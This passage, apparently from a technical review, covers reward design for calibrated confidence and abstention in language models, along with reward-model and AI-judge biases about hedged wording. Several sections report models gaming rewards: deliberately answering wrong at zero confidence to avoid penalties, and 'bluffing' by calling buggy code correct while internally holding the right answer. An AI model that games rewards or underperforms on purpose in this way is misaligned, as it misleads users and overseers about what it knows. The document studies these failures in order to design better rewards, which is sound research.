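Tests of finished models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found only one that gives any credit, and very little, for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

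To show how this discourages improvements, Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four models. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA with no penalty for a wrong answer and with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Errors cost 0, no check | Errors cost 0, with check | Errors cost 1, no check | Errors cost 1, with check |
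|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check raises every model's score if each error carries a penalty of 1 and lowers it if errors carry no penalty. A developer who compares models by accuracy would therefore reject it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

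Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is positive when *q* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model abstain below a chosen confidence *t*, a developer can therefore set *L* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
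|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

A developer can get the same result by giving *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, since this only rescales the scores. Either way, the model's choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below *t*.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question. When they did this on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

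Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models responded even less to stated penalties on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even with a stated penalty of 100. The type of question may explain some of the difference, because models may be better at detecting when they lack an obscure fact than when they have made a mistake in a calculation.

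Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They used a different penalty for each version. The last two columns below combine their results into average scores under two penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
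|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these three versions scores best under the penalty it was trained with. The models also seem to have abstained on problems where guessing would have lowered their score on average. Compared with training without a penalty, training with a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by about 5 percentage points and right answers by only 1. If the other answers stayed the same, guesses on the problems where the model abstained would have been right about one time in six, well below the 50% cutoff. With a penalty of 10, they would have been right about three times in four, below the cutoff of 91%.

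Results were more extreme on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Without a penalty, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, got about 15% of its answers wrong and almost never abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues report fewer than 2% wrong for every penalty of 1 or more. However, their held-out results for a penalty of 1 were 77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions, so up to 3% could have been wrong.

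About 80 steps into training with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the harder ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns 0. This was a failure of training rather than the best response to the penalty, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 when scored with a penalty of 20.

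A single model that adjusts to any penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by choosing a penalty at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Users would also have to specify a penalty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge people rarely do.

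### Wrong answers on purpose

A model that states a well-calibrated confidence with each answer avoids this difficulty, because each user can apply their own cutoff. The obvious way to train such a model is to score its stated confidence *c* with the Brier score. The reward is −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one.

This reward is proper, but a model can earn the maximum of 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An honest attempt with a chance *q* of being right has an expected reward of −*q*(1 − *q*), which is lower unless *q* is 0 or 1. A proper reward makes it best to report honest confidence for a given *q*, but it doesn't stop a model from changing *q* by choosing a different answer. Forecasters exploit the same weakness when they steer a decision toward the more predictable option.

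Developers can add a reward of 1 for a right answer, but the balance between the two parts matters. If the Brier penalty counts *k* times, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

*q* − *kq*(1 − *q*).

The table compares honest attempts under several rewards. Giving up, which means deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0, earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Right answer + Brier | Right answer + 2 × Brier | Right answer + log |
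|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier penalty doubled, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.12 on average for an honest attempt, so it would score higher by giving up. The same is true for any chance below 50%. With the log score, the cutoff is about 65%.

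If an application needs a model to abstain when its confidence is below 50%, a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 isn't necessarily a flaw, because it gives the user much the same information as "I don't know". But a model that stops attempting hard problems during training no longer gets practice at solving them.

### What happened in training

Chee Heng Tan and colleagues tested these rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, another small Alibaba model, on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA. In HotpotQA, a model answers each question from ten short texts, two of them relevant. They also made a version of HotpotQA with two texts removed from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant texts, medium ones lose one, and hard ones lose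 both.

Accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset when the reward was only the Brier or log score. The table shows accuracy on test questions under the other rewards.

| Questions | Right answers only | + Brier | + 2 × Brier | + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
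| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA, hard | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy, relative to training with no reward for confidence, by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The log score, which has the higher cutoff, reduced accuracy more at every level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues conclude that it was selectively giving up on harder questions.

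The mathematics results don't match the cutoffs question by question. With the doubled penalty, the model should have abstained on BigMath's hard problems, where it had about a one in three chance of being right, but its accuracy there barely fell. On DeepMath it abstained on every problem, including easy ones that it could solve 53% of the time.

Average accuracy across the dataset fits the results better. With no reward for confidence, the model was right about two thirds of the time on BigMath and HotpotQA, above both cutoffs, and less than half the time on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA. Training may therefore have taught the model a general habit of trying or giving up, which it varied by question only where difficulty was easy to see, such as when a text was missing. Four datasets are too few to confirm this, and Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to study when models give up.

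### Conditions for a reward without this flaw

Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues require that an accurate confidence always gives the best expected reward, and that this best expected reward never falls as the chance of being right rises. If *f* and *g* are smooth, both hold exactly when

- *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* at every *c*, and this ratio is never positive
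- *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0), taking each value as the limit when *c* approaches 0.

The equation in the first condition is Jolliffe and Stephenson's test for a proper score, written for rewards. The second condition is new, and it requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one even with a confidence of 0. Under a proper reward, the best expected reward is *qf*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*g*(*q*), and its slope is *f*(*q*) − *g*(*q*). This difference is smallest at 0 because *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases. If the difference isn't negative at 0, the slope is never negative, so a better chance of being right never lowers the best expected reward.

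If the Brier penalty is multiplied by *k*, *f*(0) is 1 − *k* and *g*(0) is 0, so *k* can't be more than 1. Mehul Damani and colleagues had already proposed the version with *k* = 1, which pays 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. Answering and honestly stating the chance *q* of being right then has an expected reward of *q*², which is above 0 whenever *q* is.

The log score fails at any weight if a model can state a confidence arbitrarily close to 0, because a right answer can then receive an unlimited penalty. Developers can fix this by setting a minimum confidence and giving the log score a small enough weight. Tan and colleagues set the minimum at 1/202, or about 0.5%, and multiplied the log score by 0.19. Accuracy stayed about as high as it was with no reward for confidence.

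These rewards are also connected to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model takes many tests, each with its own cutoff *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Stating a confidence of *c* counts as answering every test with a cutoff below *c* and abstaining on the rest. If each test has a weight *w*(*t*), the total rewards are

- *f*(*c*) = ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *c*
- *g*(*c*) = −∫ *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*, from 0 to *c*.

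Weights of 2(1 − *t*) give Damani and colleagues' reward. Equal weights give *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. They prove that every smooth reward that meets their conditions can be built this way, apart from constants added to *f* and *g*.

The guarantee assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate, but models often begin training overconfident. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that has a 40% chance of being right but states 95% confidence has an expected reward of −0.14. Giving up is better until its stated confidence falls below 80%. Under the hybrid, the same model's expected reward at 95% confidence is −0.85.

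This may explain an exception in Tan and colleagues' results. They describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy with no reward for confidence, but under the hybrid, accuracy was 33% on DeepMath's easy problems, compared with 53%, and 23% on the medium problems, compared with 39%. The hybrid penalizes confident errors most severely, so it gives an overconfident model the strongest incentive to give up early in training. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

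If the developer knows the penalty for wrong answers in advance, training with that penalty may still work better than relying on a stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their MATH models with one trained on a reward like Damani and colleagues'. That model abstained when its stated confidence was below the cutoff. Both approaches did equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, but Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher when there was one.

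### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Tan and colleagues ordered several rewards that meet their conditions, from those that penalize overstated confidence less than understated confidence to those that penalize it more. The reward for right answers only, which penalizes neither, is at one end, and the hybrid is at the other. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence 20 points too high or too low when it has a 60% chance of being right.

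| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Right answer + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

If the model could judge its chances exactly and training were perfect, the last five rewards would produce the same honest reports. In practice, the trained models' average confidence relative to their accuracy tended to follow the order of the table. On BigMath, the model trained only for right answers was the most overconfident, and the Overconfidence-1000 version was slightly less so. The Brier and hybrid versions were well calibrated on BigMath, so the reward that most strongly penalizes overstatement didn't make the model underconfident.

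The trend was similar on the other datasets and with two other small models, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers affected the accuracy figures.

The order may reflect the strength of the incentive as much as its direction. Under Overconfidence-1000, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward only about an eighth as much as it does under Damani and colleagues' reward. So a model that starts out overconfident would improve slowly even if the reward penalized overstating and understating equally.

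### Rewards that teach bluffing

A test can confirm a model's claim that a program has a bug if the model gives an input that makes the program fail, but a finite set of tests usually can't confirm a claim that the program is correct. If training rewards the unconfirmed claim that a program is correct, it also rewards models for making that claim about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call this a bluff and study when training leads models to do it.

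Suppose "correct" always earns *b*, while "buggy" earns *r* if the input the model supplies makes the code fail and 0 if it doesn't. If these inputs work a fraction *p* of the time, reporting a bug has an expected reward of *pr*. Training should therefore preserve honesty if *pr* is greater than *b*. With *p* = 0.77 and *r* = 1, for example, the model should learn to report bugs when "correct" earns 0.5 and to call buggy code correct when that answer earns 0.9.

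The same rule applies to abstention. If "I don't know" earns *b*, a right answer earns *r* and a wrong one earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above *b*/*r*. Bottman and Oblomkov treat answering as the honest choice here and "I don't know" as the bluff, although abstaining can be honest.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. Most runs used a 3-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They could have checked either answer, but they deliberately rewarded unproved claims that the goal follows. They also trained two models of similar size to find bugs in short Python functions, and a smaller one to answer school mathematics questions or abstain.

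They measured honesty as the share of test cases on which the model gave the honest verdict when bluffing was possible, and counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honesty at or below 20%. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. Below 1, most runs collapsed, but some recovered because the model got better at producing valid proofs or failing inputs, which raised *p* and made honesty profitable before bluffing had completely taken over.

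To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the ordinary reward with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better proofs did not increase the reward under the lottery. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four ordinary runs, but collapsed in all four lottery runs. At 0.92 on harder puzzles, three ordinary runs ended between 20% and 47% honesty, and three lottery runs ended between 0% and 0.2%. Before those runs, they had recorded a prediction that the ordinary ones would probably fail to recover but would stay above the lottery ones.

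Programs that really are correct complicate the rule. Training on them also makes the answer "correct" more likely, which carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect as a term *κ*, so that a training step increases honesty when

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*,

where *p̃* is the current success rate, weighted toward cases on which the model still gives both verdicts. At first *κ* is large, so honesty can fall even when *pr*/*b* is slightly above 1. On the programming task it fell nearly to zero before recovering. The Reinforced Hesitation run with a penalty of 10 followed a similar path, with abstention rising to 97% on easy puzzles before falling back, although it had no equivalent of the correct programs.

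Raising the reward for finding bugs helps only up to a point, because too high a reward makes models recognize fewer correct programs. At a ratio of 2, both programming models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A more promising method is to start with a high reward for the honest verdict and reduce it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, honesty stayed at 67% or more in three runs that used this method at a ratio of 0.92, compared with between 4% and 15% in runs trained at that ratio from the start.

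The model still had information about the right answer when it bluffed. On the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and the classifier could still identify the right answer after the model's honesty had fallen sharply. This gives researchers a measure of what the model believes that is separate from what it reports, which they lack for most human forecasters.

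These experiments used small models and artificial rewards, and some conditions had only one or a few runs. The formula for *κ* also averages the differing effects of individual examples, so the exact threshold may not hold for larger systems.

### From split bets to firm choices

A reward for success can also change how often a model makes each choice, even when the model never states a probability. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with a game in which the correct beliefs are known exactly. A player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time and the hammer never does, but on some chests the key never works and the hammer always does. If 5% of chests are like this, the chance that the player is facing one rises to 21% after the key fails once and to 57% after it fails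 twice.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with these probabilities. The models learned the same habit, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for winning.

With one try left, the hammer wins with probability *π*, the chance that the chest is unusual, and the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − *π*). If the model chooses the hammer a fraction *s* of the time, its expected reward is

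*sπ* + 0.8(1 − *s*)(1 − *π*).

This is linear in *s*, just as the linear score is linear in the reported probability. The best *s* is therefore 1 when *π* is above about 0.44 and 0 when *π* is below it.

| Chests on which only the hammer works | Times the key has failed | Correct belief | Chooses hammer before reward training | Chooses hammer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
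| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The models' choices moved toward 0% or 100%, as the reward favors, though not all the way. The models won more often, closing 74% to 95% of the gap to the best possible play, but their choices no longer matched the correct beliefs. If right-or-wrong training has had this effect on a model's answers, someone who judges its confidence by how often it repeats an answer could misjudge it.

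Training could reinforce using the hammer only if the model sometimes tried it. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions in the original games, models learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, models learned it in none of 90 runs, and training reduced their already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half.

Learning was usually all or nothing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine of the game's obstacles, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the obstacles and 53 for all nine. The researchers could predict a run's chance of learning to switch from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The chance was 50% with about 35 such groups and 90% with about 80. When they gave the rare case four to eight times as much training,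 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the predicted 15.1.

Their models had at most 85 million parameters and played only scripted games, and the number of groups needed varied with model size and training settings. But the mechanism may explain why a model that starts abstaining can get stuck. If every attempt in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. A model trained with a penalty of 20, as in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, may therefore almost never produce the right answers it would need to learn to stop abstaining.

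## Reward models and AI judges as scorers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether a summary is clear or advice is sensible. To score writing and advice, developers usually use another model to grade the language model's responses. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or an AI system has marked the better one. An AI judge is a general-purpose model that grades responses by following written instructions.

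### The preference loss as a log score

The usual loss for training reward models takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. If two responses have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model in effect forecasts that a rater will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The loss is the negative log score of this forecast, so it is strictly proper. If 60% of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the forecast is 60%, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

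Actual score gaps can be much larger. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 799 pairs of responses, each with one sound and one harmful piece of advice. The sound response scored 37 points higher on average. Read as a forecast, that gap gives odds of about 10 quadrillion to one that a rater will prefer the sound response. No group of raters is that reliable, even on pairs as clear-cut as these.

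### Weighted preference labels

A developer may want some labels to count more than others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the developer could weight their labels in two ways.

| Weighting | A's share of the weighted labels | Best reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +0.41 |
| Every label on this pair counts four times | 60% | +0.41 |
| Only labels for B count four times | 27% | −0.98 |

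A weight fixed for the pair in advance is a question weight and leaves the target unchanged. If the weight depends on which response won, it is an outcome weight, and by the tilting formula the gap shifts by the logarithm of the weight ratio. In this example, the gap falls by ln 4, about 1.39, so the reward model ranks B above A although most raters prefer A.

If a label's weight depends on a feature of the winning response, the weighting shifts the reward for responses with that feature. For example, if every win by a cautiously worded response counts four times, the best reward for such responses rises by ln 4, or 1.39, relative to the others. Discarding labels has the same effect, so a developer who removes half of the labels in which the shorter response won raises the reward for the longer one by ln 2, or 0.69.

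Small shifts can have large effects on the model that learns from the preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. In place of the reward, it uses a constant *β* times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised a response's probability. At the optimum, with the *β* of 0.1 that Puri and Prakash use, the unweighted labels would make A about 58 times more likely relative to B than before training, while the weighted labels would make B about 18,000 times more likely relative to A. Training normally stops well short of this optimum.

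Some developers use a margin instead, subtracting a fixed amount from the winner's lead before calculating the loss. A margin that is the same whichever response wins widens the gap between their rewards. With a margin of 1, the gap that minimizes the expected loss in the example is 0.73. The rewards still rank the responses correctly, but they overstate how often raters agree.

These shifts are deduced from the loss rather than measured. One could test them directly by training two reward models on the same pairs, weighting the winners in only one, and comparing the gaps. In a more extreme experiment, Puri and Prakash reversed the labels, training the Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful response marked as better. The share of test pairs in which harmful advice scored higher rose from 0% to 88% after the medical training and to 98% after the financial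 training. The experiment shows how easily labels can redirect a reward model, but it does not test whether weights shift the gap by the predicted amount.

DA-DPO, an existing preference-training method described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026), weights pairs by their estimated difficulty. By the argument above, this leaves the target unchanged if the difficulty estimate does not depend on which response won, but changes it if the estimate is higher when the less plausible response wins.

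### Rewards for a stated confidence

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well may still be a poor scorer of another model's stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses that raters had preferred or rejected and added a random confidence from 0 to 10. They used reward models to score copies of the same response that differed only in this number. The reward models consistently scored the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the copy with 0 to 3, even when raters had rejected the response.

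Under such a reward, a model scores best by reporting a high number, whatever it believes. Leng and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly stated high confidence in their own answers, while earlier versions of the same models gave more varied figures. The AIA Forecaster's developers suspect that such training makes models too cautious. Both could be true, because a model can be overconfident about its own answers while keeping its forecasts of world events close to 50%.

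Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred responses, and the reverse on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

*r̂* + 2(*r̂* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *r̂* is the reward for the response without its stated confidence, *r̄* is a running average of such rewards, and *s* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

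The second reward is linear in *s*, so it has the same flaw as the linear score. For a response one point above average, a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.4 to the reward and a confidence of 1 adds 1. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 1 when its expected score is above average and 0 when it is below.

Both remedies still improved calibration compared with ordinary training in tests of two language models on six question sets. On school mathematics, the first remedy lowered one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The linear reward penalized high confidence in weak responses, which probably helped because the models started out overconfident. It may have offset that error, as the linear payoff seems to have done for conservative participants in the 1966 urn experiments.

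### Rewards for cautious wording

Most responses don't state a number but may include phrases such as "possibly" or "I think", which linguists call hedges. If the writer is unsure, such a phrase matches their belief, so using it isn't hedging in the sense used for scoring rules.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models score these phrases. It compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions with known answers. A good reward model should score a cautious wrong answer above a plain wrong one, and any right answer above any wrong one. The table gives the range across the four sets. The last column gives the average drop in how often a right answer outscored a plain wrong one when the cautious phrase was added to the right answer.

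| Reward model | Cautious wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Cautious right answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall caused by caution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 |

The average fall was 22.6 points. DeBERTa, an older model, had the smallest fall, but it was already poor at recognizing right answers.

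Fein and colleagues conclude that all five models score plain wrong answers above cautious ones, but the AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options. There it scored the cautious wrong answer higher 63% of the time. It also came close to rewarding caution correctly. It scored the plain version of the right answer higher 85% of the time when it could identify that answer, and only 24% of the time when it couldn't.

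The researchers also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the confidence level that received the highest reward depended on whether the reward model had identified the right answer. The correlation ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the better reward models connect confidence with correctness, but only weakly.

Much of the penalty on cautious phrases was easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated cautious from plain answers, then subtracted it. The drop caused by caution shrank to less than 2 points in four models and became a 3.6-point gain in DeBERTa. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They found the direction using the same cautious phrase as in the main test, but a check on other kinds of responses also showed a shift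 toward cautious ones.

The bias may come partly from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an average reward of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confidently worded ones and −1.86 for cautious ones. Human raters' choices showed a bias against cautious wording but none in favor of confident wording. By contrast, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), cautious wording had almost no effect on people judging whether answers were correct, with an accuracy of 87.0% compared with 87.3%. Raters may therefore penalize caution when choosing the response they prefer but ignore it when judging correctness.

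### AI judges disagree about caution

The same 2024 study found that AI judges, unlike people, were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Later evidence varies with the judge and the task. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers assessed versions of scientific papers rewritten in more or less confident language. Removing the added emphasis from the confident versions made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favored the versions that kept it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples of Llama models marking down interview answers that began "I try to". These examples are weak evidence of the bias, because the models' stated reasons were generality and lack of detail.

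Liang and colleagues found the opposite bias in judges of image descriptions. They took 96 responses from an image model, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added an opening phrase about the image and a closing sentence with no new information. The average scores from three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, started between 2.1 and 2.4 and rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points.

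The experiment made all three edits together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from caution. A higher score for caution also isn't necessarily a bias. The judges had flagged more than half of the original responses as containing invented details, and when there is no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a less serious error than "there is a dog." The judges' flags hardly changed after the edits, with two judges each flagging three fewer responses and the third flagging one fewer.

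The preference also appears in training data. Liang and colleagues examined pairs of similar-length responses that an earlier model, GPT-4V, had rated. The preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many cautious phrases as the rejected ones. After DPO training on pairs labeled by AI judges, an image model used 2.3 times as many cautious phrases as before. On one test, the share of its responses with at least one rose from 11% to 55%. The counts before and after training aren't adjusted for length, so longer responses could explain part of the increase.

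One reason the results conflict may be that the graders use different criteria. A judge checking for invented details has reason to accept weaker claims, while a reward model trained on general preferences may treat "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign of a poor answer. None of these studies tested both kinds of grader on the same responses.

### A preference for caution that nobody labeled

Reward models can also learn to favor cautious wording by accident. As a control for their experiments on harmful advice, Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labeled as better. The politer answers were 29% longer and contained 37% more hedge words.

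Puri and Prakash then measured how strongly the reward gap between two responses correlated with the difference in their hedge words. The correlation rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards, which shows that labels for one quality can change how a reward model scores another. The reward model may not have learned to reward caution itself, because politeness, length and caution went together in the training pairs.

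Puri and Prakash used two Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues also tested. Both models heavily penalized answers that opened with "I'm not entirely sure". If hedge words in general brought the same penalty, the starting correlation should have been clearly negative, but it was 0.07. The penalty may therefore apply more to admitting doubt about the whole answer than to using words like "usually" in the middle of a paragraph.

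### A penalty on vague captions

Developers sometimes penalize caution deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write detailed image captions. An AI judge compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks them against the image. The reward depends on how many errors the caption has and how serious they are, compared with the reference.

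A captioning model could avoid errors under this reward by writing "possibly a wolf" or "a wolf or a dog". The developers therefore told the judge to treat vague wording as an error when the image is clear, but to accept it when the image is ambiguous. They also multiplied the reward by

exp(−0.1 × excess),

where the excess is the number of vague phrases beyond one free phrase per 90 words. A program counts the phrases from a fixed list that includes "appears", "might be" and "hard to tell". Five excess phrases reduce the reward by 39%.

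The developers tested the penalty by training with and without it. The penalty cut vague phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, just below the free allowance of about 1.1, but it didn't clearly make captions more accurate. On 160 test images, invented details fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000, errors beyond those in the reference caption rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

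The test also didn't check whether the phrases it removed were justified. Unlike the judge, the program penalizes vague wording even when the image is ambiguous, so it can reward bluffing. Suppose a caption is as good as the reference, which gives a reward of 0.5, the judge has found ten differences, and the caption has already used all the vague phrases allowed without penalty. One more vague phrase lowers the reward by 0.048, even if the judge accepts it. A definite claim that is a serious error lowers it by 0.050. The model therefore scores better on average by guessing than by being vague, unless the guess has more than about a 95% chance of being wrong.

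### Cautious words and stated probabilities

A proper score needs a number, and a cautious phrase doesn't supply one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) assigns each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence, estimated with several language models, instead of a single figure. This spread matters for scoring. Suppose each reader turns a phrase into a probability, and the writer receives the average Brier penalty across readers. If the event has a chance *q*, and readers' figures have mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected penalty is

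*q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² + *v*.

When the chance of an event is 70%, a phrase that readers take to mean 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, adds 0.0225 to the unavoidable penalty. A phrase that they take to mean 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, adds 0.0125. A writer limited to these two phrases therefore does better with the one that overstates the chance. Stating "70%" would add nothing to the penalty if readers took the number literally.

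Hedges in language models' answers are also a weak sign of whether those answers are right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of answers with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one, but about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong. Forecasting that same chance of error for every answer would give an average Brier penalty of 0.247. Using the separate error rates for hedged and unhedged answers would lower it only to 0.239.
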